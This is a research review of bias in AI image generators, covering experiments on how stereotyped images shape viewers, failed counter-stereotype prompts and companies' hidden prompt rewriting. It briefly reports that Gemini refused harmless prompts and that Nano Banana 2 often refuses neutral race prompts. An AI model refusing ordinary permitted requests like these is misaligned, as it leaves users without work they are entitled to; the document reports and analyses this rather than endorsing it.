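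Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 64% of the time after seeing a single page of balanced pictures and 39% of the time after a page of mostly male ones. In a later experiment, 128 people chose to hire women more often after seeing mostly female pages than after mostly male ones.

The effect would probably be smaller for familiar jobs. Someone who has never heard of a peruker can reasonably guess from a page of pictures of men that most perukers are men, but preferring the male applicant for that reason is harder to defend. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the effect on hiring came through participants' changed idea of a typical worker.

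In the first experiment, participants already assumed that these workers were men, so the mostly male pages barely changed their view. Most of the change came from the balanced pages. The gap between 64% and 39% therefore shows that the choice of pictures matters, but much of it may reflect the benefit of balanced pictures rather than harm from stereotyped ones.

### Familiar jobs

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) used better-known jobs from science, technology and the arts. In a nationally representative US sample, 423 people finished the task. Participants used either Google Images or Google News to look up 22 jobs, and uploaded a picture or a written description of each. A control group instead looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the job on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

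The uploaded pictures were much more gendered than the texts, which often didn't mention gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of their gender associations differed by 0.42. Participants' own ratings differed by only 0.06, about a seventh as much. The difference in ratings was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after reading and −0.62 after looking at pictures. The text group and the control group gave almost identical ratings, which suggests that the pictures strengthened the association, not that the texts weakened it.

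Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A higher score meant a stronger automatic link between men and science. The image group scored higher than the control group, immediately and three days later. This is the only evidence of a lasting effect in any of these experiments. Guilbeault and colleagues treat it as suggestive, partly because researchers disagree about how reliable the test is. They don't report a three-day follow-up for the ratings.

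In a later study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online images show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. They then had 459 people search Google for images of occupations, which strengthened the participants' association of women with youth and affected whom they preferred to hire. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same age gap in almost every combination of job and image generator they tested, so generated images could plausibly have a similar effect, but this experiment used only search results.

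### What happens with generated images?

The clearest evidence that generated images can strengthen a stereotype comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed white men. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly saw six photographs of real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. The participants then saw the generated headshots, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

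The share of choices going to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). The effect is probably real, and a follow-up experiment replicated it, but its size is uncertain. Participants knew they were looking at AI-generated financial managers just before they were asked about financial managers, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about. The researchers didn't test whether the change lasted.

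*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered experiments in which participants looked at six generated faces and then estimated a percentage instead of making a choice. In the first experiment, they saw six chefs, dietitians or journalists and estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are white. One group saw six white faces from Stable Diffusion XL. Another saw one face from each of six racial groups, made with a version of the model that the researchers had retrained for diversity. A separate group of 135 people answered each question without seeing any faces.

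Diverse faces lowered the estimates in all four experiments. Stereotyped faces raised them in three, but did not raise the estimate of how many workers are white. Telling participants that the images came from an artist rather than an AI made no significant difference. An "AI-generated" label may therefore do little to protect viewers, although samples of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

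The third and fourth experiments come closest to testing depiction bias with generated images, because the group stayed the same and only its appearance changed. Participants in the third experiment saw six Middle Eastern men, either all with beards or with varied facial hair. Those who saw only bearded men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards. The fourth experiment found the same for women and head coverings. These results show that a uniform set of pictures can make a group seem more uniform, although beards and headscarves by themselves indicate little about status or danger.

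AlDahoul and colleagues call a lower estimate a reduction in bias. That is true only if people's estimates were too high before, and the researchers didn't compare the answers with true figures. A set of pictures in which half the women cover their hair is accurate only if about half of Middle Eastern women do. Participants had to describe the skin tone and facial hair or head covering in every picture before giving their estimate, which drew more attention to these features than a glance at an advertisement would.

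### A result that points the other way

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,881 people in total. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts such as "a physicist" from a list and saw four images for each of twelve jobs, all made in advance with Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed a woman. Participants then took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked brilliance with men rather than women.

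Stereotyped images didn't raise the scores compared with images of objects such as DVDs. Balanced images had no effect either. Only images that reversed the stereotype, with four female physicists and four male nurses, lowered them.

This result can be reconciled with Glickman and Sharot's because the two experiments measured different things. Glickman and Sharot asked participants about the same job they had just seen. Sim and colleagues tested whether a picture of a male physicist affected a general association between men and genius, which is a less direct effect. That association was also strong before participants saw any images, so a few more male physicists may have added little to what participants had absorbed over a lifetime.

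Across the experiments, pictures that depart from a stereotype change people's answers more reliably than pictures that confirm it. Balanced pages accounted for most of the effect in Vlasceanu and Amodio's first experiment, and diverse faces had an effect in all four of AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments. If this pattern holds, biased generators may do harm mainly by keeping existing beliefs in place, which is easy to miss in an experiment designed to detect an increase in stereotyping.

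People's preferences make it harder to use image generators to reduce prejudice. In the third study by Sim and colleagues, fewer than 5% of participants preferred the reversed images, the only kind that had lowered implicit bias. Most wanted the images to match the real workforce or to be more balanced.

In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults, people made fewer biased choices of content when fewer of the options were stereotyped, according to the summary of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*. Awareness alone didn't stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

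### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments varied relational bias, such as whether a man directs a woman or she directs him. Participants saw single faces or pages of people at work, and the researchers mostly changed how many people belonged to each group. Any claim about how relational bias affects viewers is therefore an inference from these studies and from older work on advertising and film. The same is true of claims about caste and disability.

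Most of the experiments also did not test long-term exposure. They gave people one session and tested them straight away, whereas real users may see thousands of generated images a year. The effects could add up, or they could level off once a viewer already expects the stereotype. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often expressed more sexist views, which fits the first possibility. But it could equally be that people with such views, or groups in which such views are common, use image generators more.

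### How has stereotype threat held up?

Audit papers often mention a second way such images could cause harm, which is by affecting members of the groups depicted rather than how others judge them. Stereotype threat is the idea that fear of confirming a stereotype about one's group lowers one's performance. In the standard experiment, women take a maths test after hearing something that reminds them of the stereotype about women and maths. Bianchi and colleagues' policy brief relies on this idea, and AlDahoul and colleagues cite it as a reason to worry about biased images.

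The evidence for stereotype threat has weakened, at least for women and maths. FORRT's *Stereotype Threat*, a textbook chapter, notes that published studies found the effect more often than unpublished ones did, a sign that journals may have favoured positive results. The chapter also describes a preregistered replication by Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), who tested 2,064 Dutch high-school students and found no overall effect on girls' maths scores. The effect didn't appear under particular conditions either, such as a harder test or high maths anxiety.

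A more recent *Registered Replication Report* repeated a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens. Across nine direct replications, women in the stereotype-threat condition scored no differently on average from women in the low-threat conditions.

Defenders reply that the effect depends on time and place. Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, argues that stereotypes about women and maths have weakened, so experiments have less of a threat to trigger. She points to a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect has declined over time for women but not for Black people taking intellectual tests. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a failed replication can always be blamed on a faded stereotype or the wrong setting.

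Stereotype threat is weak support for the claim that generated pictures of male engineers lower women's test scores. The question is less settled for race. In both cases, applying findings about remarks made before a test to generated pictures is guesswork until someone tests it.

### Generated poverty in aid campaigns

Some organisations already use stereotyped images on purpose. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that aid groups were using AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty in their campaigns. Arsenii Alenichev, who studies global health imagery at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, had collected more than 100 such pictures from social media campaigns by charities and individuals. The pictures showed familiar scenes, such as children with empty plates on cracked earth.

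The organisations' reasons are practical and partly ethical. A generated picture costs far less than sending a photographer, which matters more after cuts to aid budgets. It also needs no consent and can't expose a real victim. The Dutch branch of the charity Plan International used generated images in a 2023 campaign against child marriage, including one of a girl with a black eye. Plan said this protected the privacy and dignity of real girls, but by 2025 it had adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children.

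Alenichev calls the pictures "poverty porn 2.0", after an older term for charity photographs that exploit suffering to raise money. Critics argue that the pictures expose no real child but still stereotype African or Asian children as helpless, and that nobody in them can object to how they appear. Aid agencies spent years developing rules for photographing people with dignity, and using generated images can bypass the consent those rules require.

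Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different people. No one knows how much such a campaign changes what donors believe. The results with bearded faces in AlDahoul and colleagues' third experiment suggest that a series of similar pictures could lead viewers to overestimate how many people in a region live in poverty, but participants in that experiment were not looking at images of poverty or deciding whether to give money.

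## What happens when a user asks for the opposite of the stereotype?

A user who notices that a model draws poor people as Black can ask it for a white poor person instead. This is a counter-stereotype prompt, which explicitly asks for the opposite of the stereotype. It is free and needs no access to the model's internals, so it is usually the first remedy people try.

### Early attempts with Stable Diffusion and DALL·E

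Bianchi and colleagues tried several such prompts on Stable Diffusion in 2022. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, with a few stereotypically white features such as blue eyes. Many of the faces for "a white terrorist" had the long beards that American stereotypes attribute to Middle Eastern men.

The model also had trouble depicting an African man with an expensive home. The prompt "a photo of an African man and his fancy house" produced a simple hut or broken building, and replacing "fancy house" with "mansion" didn't help. When the researchers described the man as wealthy, he appeared in a suit, but the house stayed the same. A Google image search for "African man and his mansion" found a man in opulent African clothing outside an ornate house, so such pictures existed on the web.

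Adding a more general request, "from diverse cultures", sometimes worked. It produced more varied images of software developers and flight attendants but made little difference to "exotic" people or terrorists, whose faces still fitted the stereotype across 100 images of each. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model interpreted "diverse" as "different from white Americans". If so, adding the phrase would reinforce the stereotypes the user was trying to avoid.

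OpenAI had already added safeguards to DALL·E, and the model's pictures of workers showed a range of skin tones and genders. But it still showed an African man beside a plainer, more worn house than the one it showed beside an American man. When the prompt put both men beside one house, the house was in good condition.

DALL·E also failed to show a disabled woman leading a meeting, as described earlier. When the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the problem disappeared, so DALL·E could draw a woman leading a meeting, but apparently not when she was disabled.

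Most of these results are single examples, and the DALL·E images came from the first page of results for each prompt. The examples show that an ordinary user could state a request clearly and still not get it. But a few wordings can't establish Bianchi and colleagues' conclusion that Stable Diffusion could not separate poverty from Blackness whatever the prompt said.

### Black doctors and white children

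In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, then at Oxford, and two colleagues tried to reverse the "white saviour" image, in which a white doctor helps suffering African children. They gave Midjourney 5.1, a commercial image generator, prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". One prompt for a Black African doctor helping poor and sick white children produced a white doctor helping Black children, according to Oxford's Ethox Centre.

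The counts come from *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white*, an NPR story on the website of Michigan Public, a local station. Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 images, or about 6%. The children's race was wrong far more often. They were always Black according to a caption in the story, but "almost always" according to the main text, which shows one exception, a Black healer holding the hands of a white child.

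Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children separately, but it failed when the request combined them. The team also made 152 images of traditional African healers helping white children, and 25 of them showed white men dressed in beads and bold African-style prints.

The results don't look like random mix-ups, although older generators often confused the traits of two people in one picture. If Midjourney had given both people the same skin colour at random, it should have drawn many white doctors with white children, but it drew few white doctors at all. A better alternative explanation is that the word "African" set the scene in Africa, where most children are Black. The team could have tested this by asking for Black British doctors. Alenichev told NPR that he wasn't designing a rigorous study, and the results are best treated as a striking demonstration.

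### Meta's mixed couples

In April 2024 Mia Sato, a reporter at The Verge, asked Meta's image generator for an Asian man with a white wife. She also tried "Asian man and Caucasian friend", according to PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Is Horrible at Generating Mixed-Race Couples* (2024). She tried dozens of times, and the tool kept drawing two Asian people. VentureBeat reported that her one accurate image came from a prompt for an Asian woman with a Caucasian husband, and that it showed a young woman with a noticeably older man.

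CNN then found the same problem with other couples, according to RetailWire's *Meta's AI Image Generator Faces Difficulties Representing Interracial Couples* (2024). When asked for a white woman with an Asian husband, or an Asian woman with a white husband, Meta's tool produced an East Asian couple. When asked for a Black woman with a white husband, it produced some Black couples. The tool therefore seems to have generally tended to give both partners the same race. The open models in the BiasIG benchmark, by contrast, could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife but not an East Asian husband with a white wife.

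NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reports that a week after Sato's article, the tool could draw an Asian man with a white woman, though it still failed on some prompts. Meta may have fixed this particular request because of the publicity, in which case similar requests that no journalist had tried could still have failed.

### Comparing requests for and against the stereotype

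Image generators miss many details in prompts, so a model that fails on half of all counter-stereotype requests isn't necessarily biased. It might fail just as often on other requests. To test for bias, researchers also need to measure how often the same model follows requests that agree with the stereotype.

Dai and colleagues designed IMPLICIT-Bench, released in September 2026, to make this comparison. It matches each of its 1,831 neutral prompts with a stereotype prompt and an opposite prompt for the same scene. If the neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field," the stereotype prompt changes "a person" to "a Black person", and the opposite prompt changes it to "a White person".

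To select these sets from a larger pool, Dai and colleagues had Qwen-Image, an open model, draw every prompt from three seeds, and two judge models scored each image for stereotyping. The researchers then calculated how far the neutral image leaned towards the stereotype:

lean = |n − o| − |n − s|

Here n, o and s are the scores for the neutral, opposite and stereotype images. If they are 4, 1 and 5, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. The researchers kept a set if either judge gave it a positive average lean over the three seeds. Requiring both judges to agree would have left only 978 sets.

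To measure whether Qwen-Image followed a request, a judge model labeled the finished image with one of the two attributes, here "Black person" and "White person", or with "neither". The judge wasn't given the prompt that had produced the image, and the two attributes were listed in random order.

Overall, Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of the requests for the stereotype and 48.1% of the requests for its opposite. Dai and colleagues then grouped the scenes by the strength of the default, measured by how many of the three neutral images showed the stereotype. They did the same with Stable Diffusion 3, which had not been used to choose the prompts.

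| Model and default | Stereotype request followed | Opposite request followed | Stereotype drawn despite opposite request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, 0 of 3 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image, 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image, 3 of 3 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 0 of 3 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 1 or 2 of 3 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
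| Stable Diffusion 3, 3 of 3 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

In scenes with no default, both models followed requests for the stereotype and for its opposite about equally often, so they have no general difficulty with counter-stereotype prompts. Where the default was strongest, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite in these scenes, Stable Diffusion 3 drew the stereotype more often than the opposite.

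In one of the failures, Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it still drew a man in every image they sampled.

### What does the gap between 97% and 54% mean?

The 54% is more informative than the 97%. In these scenes, the model had already drawn the stereotype in all three neutral images, so requesting it required no change.

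The share of opposite requests that succeed also doesn't fall as the default gets stronger. Qwen-Image followed 39% of them in scenes with no default and about 53% in each of the two groups with a default. The type of failure does change. Most failed images showed neither attribute when there was no default, perhaps because the attribute was hard to draw or see, but most showed the stereotype when the default was strong.

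The pattern is clearer when images labelled "neither" are left out. Among the rest, Qwen-Image followed the opposite request in 93% of images where it had no default, 81% where the default was moderate and 63% where it was strong. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 were 87%, 62% and 44%. In both models, the stereotype replaced the requested attribute more often when the default was stronger.

The result held with a different judge and with new seeds. When GPT-5.4 grouped the scenes and labelled the images, Qwen-Image followed 97.0% of stereotype requests and 59.4% of opposite ones in the strongest group. Dai and colleagues also made new images for 300 of the sets from three new seeds, and the figures for the strongest group were 97.6% and 51.9%.

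The 54% figure is not the success rate for everyday counter-stereotype prompts, because of how Dai and colleagues selected the prompts. In a sample of 300 rejected sets, most of which had no default, Qwen-Image followed 53.5% of opposite requests and 45.2% of stereotype requests on new seeds. The selection may also have removed some of the worst failures. If an opposite request changes nothing, the neutral and opposite images get the same score, so the lean can't be positive and the set tends to drop out.

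The study is also correlational. Dai and colleagues sorted existing scenes by their defaults instead of strengthening or weakening a default, and scenes with strong defaults may differ in other ways. One likely difference is in the cues the scene itself provides. A language model examined the neutral prompts of 300 candidate sets and found a cue favouring one side in 63% of them. For example, "A person at a grocery counter counting a few bills" already suggests someone short of money. If the prompt asks for a rich person there and the image shows someone who looks poor, the image model may be giving weight to the rest of the sentence, not to a social stereotype. The mover example is harder to explain this way, because nothing about a house move rules out a woman.

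### Four kinds of bias that the judges couldn't see

Some attributes barely show in a picture. One set of prompts in the benchmark describes a person with autism, and then a person without autism, playing with balloons at a birthday party. No judge could reliably tell these images apart, so a low rate of stereotypes on this set wouldn't show that the model avoids stereotypes.

Dai and colleagues checked in two ways whether each attribute is visible in images. If it is, requests for the stereotype and its opposite should often both succeed from the same seed, and judges should seldom answer "neither" for neutral images. Four of the 11 bias types failed both checks: socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality. For these types, both requests succeeded in at most 12% of cases, and the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of neutral images.

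These four types account for only 151 of the 1,831 sets, and leaving them out changes the 54% by less than a percentage point. But they include poverty and disability, the subjects of Bianchi and colleagues' most troubling examples. The benchmark includes some prompts about poverty under race, such as "wealthy Eritrean people", but it can't provide a reliable rate for cases like the disabled woman leading a meeting. The judge also checks each image for only one attribute, so it would count a woman mover as a success even if she stood watching while a man carried the boxes.

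### Do the results apply to commercial models?

Dai and colleagues gave GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 only the neutral prompts, so the 54% doesn't apply to them. GPT Image 2 might follow more opposite requests than the open models because it follows prompts better. It matched the neutral prompt in 99.6% of its images, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image and 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3, and Qwen-Image also followed more opposite requests than Stable Diffusion 3. But GPT Image 2 might also do worse, because it had the highest average stereotyping score of the four models on neutral prompts, and in the open models, strong defaults went with more stereotypes in response to opposite requests.

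Nano Banana 2 often refuses even neutral prompts about race, so a user who asks it for the opposite of a racial stereotype may get no image.

### Moving the worker somewhere else

A user might also try the less direct approach of changing the scene. If pictures of hospitals lead a model to draw nurses as women in uniform, it might draw a nurse in a supermarket differently. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 92 jobs and four open models: FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image.

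The images came from three kinds of prompt. The first named only the job, as in "a photo of a doctor". The second added a related place or activity, such as a clinic. The third added an unrelated one, such as a park or supermarket. Different wordings and ten seeds for each prompt brought the total to 66,240 images. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, described each image under 30 headings, including gender, clothing, objects, mood and camera angle. On 1,200 images, its descriptions agreed with the consensus of three human annotators 82.6% of the time.

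Gender hardly changed across the three kinds of prompt. Nurses were women in 99% of images from every model, and dancers were women in at least 98%. Mechanics were men in 94% to 100% of images, and politicians were men in at least 98%. Some work clothes and tools also appeared at similar rates in all three conditions, with aprons on about a third of bakers and gloves on about 30% of welders.

Kolli and colleagues chose these examples from 96,310 labels to illustrate persistence, so the examples don't show how persistent a typical association is. They do help locate the source of the gender default. Nurses are no less likely to be women when the prompt places them in a supermarket, so the word "nurse" alone seems to be enough to produce a woman. Clothes are more ambiguous, because someone who asks for a baker in a park may want an apron to show that the person is a baker.

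The study's headline result depends on how the scores are averaged. Kolli and colleagues measured the uniformity of the images with the formula OpenBias uses for severity, where a higher score means more uniform images. The average score rose from 0.452 without a scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes when they pooled all the jobs, but it fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when they scored each job separately and then averaged the scores.

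The pooled score can rise even as the average score for each job falls. Suppose a model normally shows every baker in an apron and every welder in a mask, but shows most of them in plain jackets when the prompt places them in a park. The two jobs then look more alike, which raises the pooled score, while the images of each job become less uniform, which lowers that job's own score. Unrelated scenes therefore made different workers look more similar without strengthening the typical image of each job. The average score for each job fell only slightly, though, so changing the scene did little to weaken that image.

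Rewording the prompts also seemed to make little difference. Kolli and colleagues report that 93.3% of the links between a job and a label did not change statistically significantly across different wordings, places and activities. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the images for prompts without a scene, and a test can rarely detect a change in something so uncommon. Labels for camera settings appeared in 23.5% of those images, and only 64.9% of these labels were stable. The consistently high figures for gender in particular jobs are more convincing.

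### Where naming the attribute works

Models usually comply when a prompt names the gender directly instead of hinting at it through the scene. To check their judge model, Kolli and colleagues put attributes into prompts such as "a photo of a male bartender". The requested gender appeared in 99% to 100% of the images from all four models. The requested skin tone appeared in only 50% of images from FLUX.1 and about 73% from the two Stable Diffusion models, but in 100% from Qwen-Image. These figures are close to best-case, because the researchers chose attributes that the models already tended to draw for each job. Some of the apparent failures could also be mistakes by the judge model.

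IMPLICIT-Bench is a harder test because a model has to draw both the stereotype and its opposite from the same seed. According to one judge, Qwen-Image did this in 57% of cases for age, 53% for gender, 35% for race and 20% for religion. Part of the difference is probably that some traits are easier to see than others. An elderly person looks different from a teenager, but an atheist serving meals at a charity event looks much like a Christian doing the same.

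In both studies, a request is most likely to work when it concerns one clearly visible trait of one person, especially gender. Most of the early failures came from requests that required the model to combine a group with wealth or authority, or to give two people in one picture different races and different roles.

Even a successful request may change only the trait it names. Stable Diffusion put the wealthy African man in a suit but did not change his house. When prompts in the POSE audit specified both job and gender, the women in the images still posed more and worked less than the men. A user could add instructions, such as "examining the dog" for the veterinarian, but first has to notice what is wrong with the picture.

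Some generators also accept pictures as part of the request. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, wanted images of elegant older Africans on a fashion runway. When he typed prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" into Midjourney, he got "tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people", he told NPR in the Michigan Public story. He then supplied about 40 pictures, including photos of his parents and of fashion shows, and edited some of the faces and bodies in Photoshop. Guided by these pictures, Midjourney drew older Africans in luxurious fabrics striding down a runway.

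## What happens when the company or a language model rewrites the prompt?

Users can ask for the opposite of a stereotype only if they notice it first. Automatic prompt rewriting doesn't depend on users noticing, and a company can apply it to millions of prompts. But the software has to infer which details the user left open and which stereotype the prompt is likely to bring out.

### Adding a phrase about fairness

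The simplest correction adds a stock phrase to the prompt. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, took prompts such as "a photo of a lawyer" and added "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". The phrase doesn't request a man or a woman. The researchers tested such phrases on Stable Diffusion and two smaller open models, minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini, and measured the gender gap within each job:

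gap = Σ |mₖ − wₖ| / Σ (mₖ + wₖ)

Here mₖ and wₖ are the numbers of images that show men and women in job k. The gap is 0 if every job is evenly split and 1 if each job has only one gender, so all-male doctors and all-female nurses don't cancel out.

The phrase reduced the gap from 0.84 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion. On average, the more common gender in a job fell from 92% of the images to about 86%. The gap also fell for minDALL·E (0.68 to 0.43) and DALL·E-mini (0.90 to 0.80). But DALL·E-mini's gap fell further, to 0.71, when the researchers added "if compassion is the basis of morality", which has nothing to do with gender. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any unusual text. The irrelevant phrases did not reduce Stable Diffusion's gap, so the gender phrase's effect on that model is more convincing.

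The phrase also led Stable Diffusion to draw more women than men as police officers, reversing the original bias. Human raters, who looked at only two jobs, judged an average of 3 Stable Diffusion images per job to be good, down from 8.5 without the phrase. Bansal and colleagues say they are not recommending such phrases as a practical remedy.

### Neutral wording in other languages

Another approach is to remove gendered words from the prompt. This is harder in languages such as German and French, where most job titles have a gender and the masculine form also serves as the neutral one. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested five multilingual models with prompts in nine languages. It compared job titles with descriptions that avoid them, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an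 accountant.

The descriptions reduced the gender skew on average, but the images were still far from evenly split. The skew also appeared with prompts in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, so gendered grammar can't be the only cause. The models drew women almost every time when the prompt used an explicitly feminine job title, so they could draw a female firefighter, though they rarely did so by default.

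In German, the researchers also tried the gender star, a spelling used to include everyone. It merges the masculine "Jurist" (lawyer) and the feminine "Juristin" into "Jurist\*in". Using it often changed the person in the image from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse. One model's text encoder split the word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, and the ending seems to have had most of the influence on the image.

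Job titles mostly produced portraits, while descriptions often produced people at work in a detailed setting. That could help someone worried about images of women posing instead of working, but the researchers had asked for faces. With descriptions, the model MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, up from 109 with job titles.

A noun's grammatical gender can influence the images even when the noun has only one form. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested DALL·E 3, Ideogram and Flux with nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the French "une sentinelle", a feminine word for a guard. Masculine nouns with feminine associations produced 73% men, compared with 22% for the English equivalents. Feminine nouns with masculine associations produced 38% women, compared with 28% in English.

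Grammar does not explain all of this difference, because some translations are inexact. The English word "gossip" can mean a person, for example, but the study's French and German equivalents, "commérage" and "Tratsch", mean only the talk. The results still matter for commercial products, which Friedrich and colleagues note may translate prompts into English before generating images. Translation is a form of rewriting, and a system that turned the German "Ärztin" (female doctor) into "doctor" would discard the gender the user had specified.

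### OpenAI's corrections in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI announced its first automatic correction on July 18, 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*. The correction applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since rises from 1% to 12% and from 8% to 96% are both 12-fold increases.

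OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then adjusted the instructions to ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, so that it would describe more varied people when the user had left this open.

OpenAI tested several versions of this system and scored how closely each followed its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the adjusted ones 64.0. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt a second time raised the score to 75.3, and a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. OpenAI knew that these two versions scored higher but launched the one that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

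OpenAI's bias evaluations checked whether the rewriting added race and gender to the right prompts, and in what proportions. These evaluations can't detect bias in how the generator draws the people described. Wan and Chang found that DALL·E 3's two-person images mostly showed men in stereotypically male jobs, months after OpenAI had introduced the rewriting. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* reports that a set of 20 DALL·E images of "a successful person" also lacked diversity.

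The system card also describes how rewriting went wrong. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. A word describing one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an Asian guitarist, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but this did not happen with an African guitarist.

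### Gemini's false history

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after launching that feature.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, described two mistakes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the user's prompt, the model or both, so prompt rewriting may not have been the only cause. But any correction that applies the same range of people to "a German soldier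 in 1943" as to "a person walking a dog" will repeat the first mistake.

### How much historical accuracy does a diversity prompt cost?

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem with 756 groups of people from historical events. A language model used Wikipedia to record which races or genders took part in each. Two people checked a sample of these records and found about 93% correct. The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw each group, with and without a phrase requesting diversity, and used software to label the faces.

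The paper's main result is that diversity phrases reduced accuracy by 11.03% on average. The results for race in DALL·E 3 are easier to interpret. For each image, the researchers checked seven racial categories and counted how many the model had correctly included or left out. Without a diversity phrase, 64.9% were correct. Adding either of two phrases lowered this by about eight percentage points, to about 56.5%. Even without a phrase, the model and the labelling software together were wrong about a third of the time.

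The results for gender are less reliable. For one of the phrases, the paper gives the same four scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which is probably a copying error. Another headline figure, a 181.66% rise in the gap between the diversity of the images and that of the real groups, depends on those scores.

Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before DALL·E 3 drew the image, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added this to the prompt. Accuracy on race then rose to between 68.6% and 69.5%, more than making up for the loss, even though the prompt still requested diversity. Looking up facts works for a historical event because there is a correct answer, but it can't settle who should appear in a picture of "a firefighter".

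### Should companies correct images unasked?

The Gemini episode became a political issue in the United States. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. One of its examples of the problem is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. The order does not restrict what companies may offer the public.

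Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed Gemini's images on a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant attempt that went wrong. The objection to hidden correction applies whatever Google's motives were, because users expect the system to draw what they describe, and a company that quietly adds to their prompt imposes its own view of what the picture should show. OpenAI acknowledges in the DALL·E 3 system card that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own and conflict with what the user wants.

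The argument for correction is that an uncorrected model isn't neutral either. It draws the kinds of people its training data made most likely, which for DALL·E 3 meant mostly young white women. Raghavan argued that Gemini has users all over the world and that someone asking for football players may want to see a range of people.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Raghavan accepted that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate response. They still disagree about prompts such as "a firefighter", where the user states no preference and any default favours some group. Showing users the rewritten prompt, as OpenAI already does for developers, would partly answer the objection, because users could reject the change.

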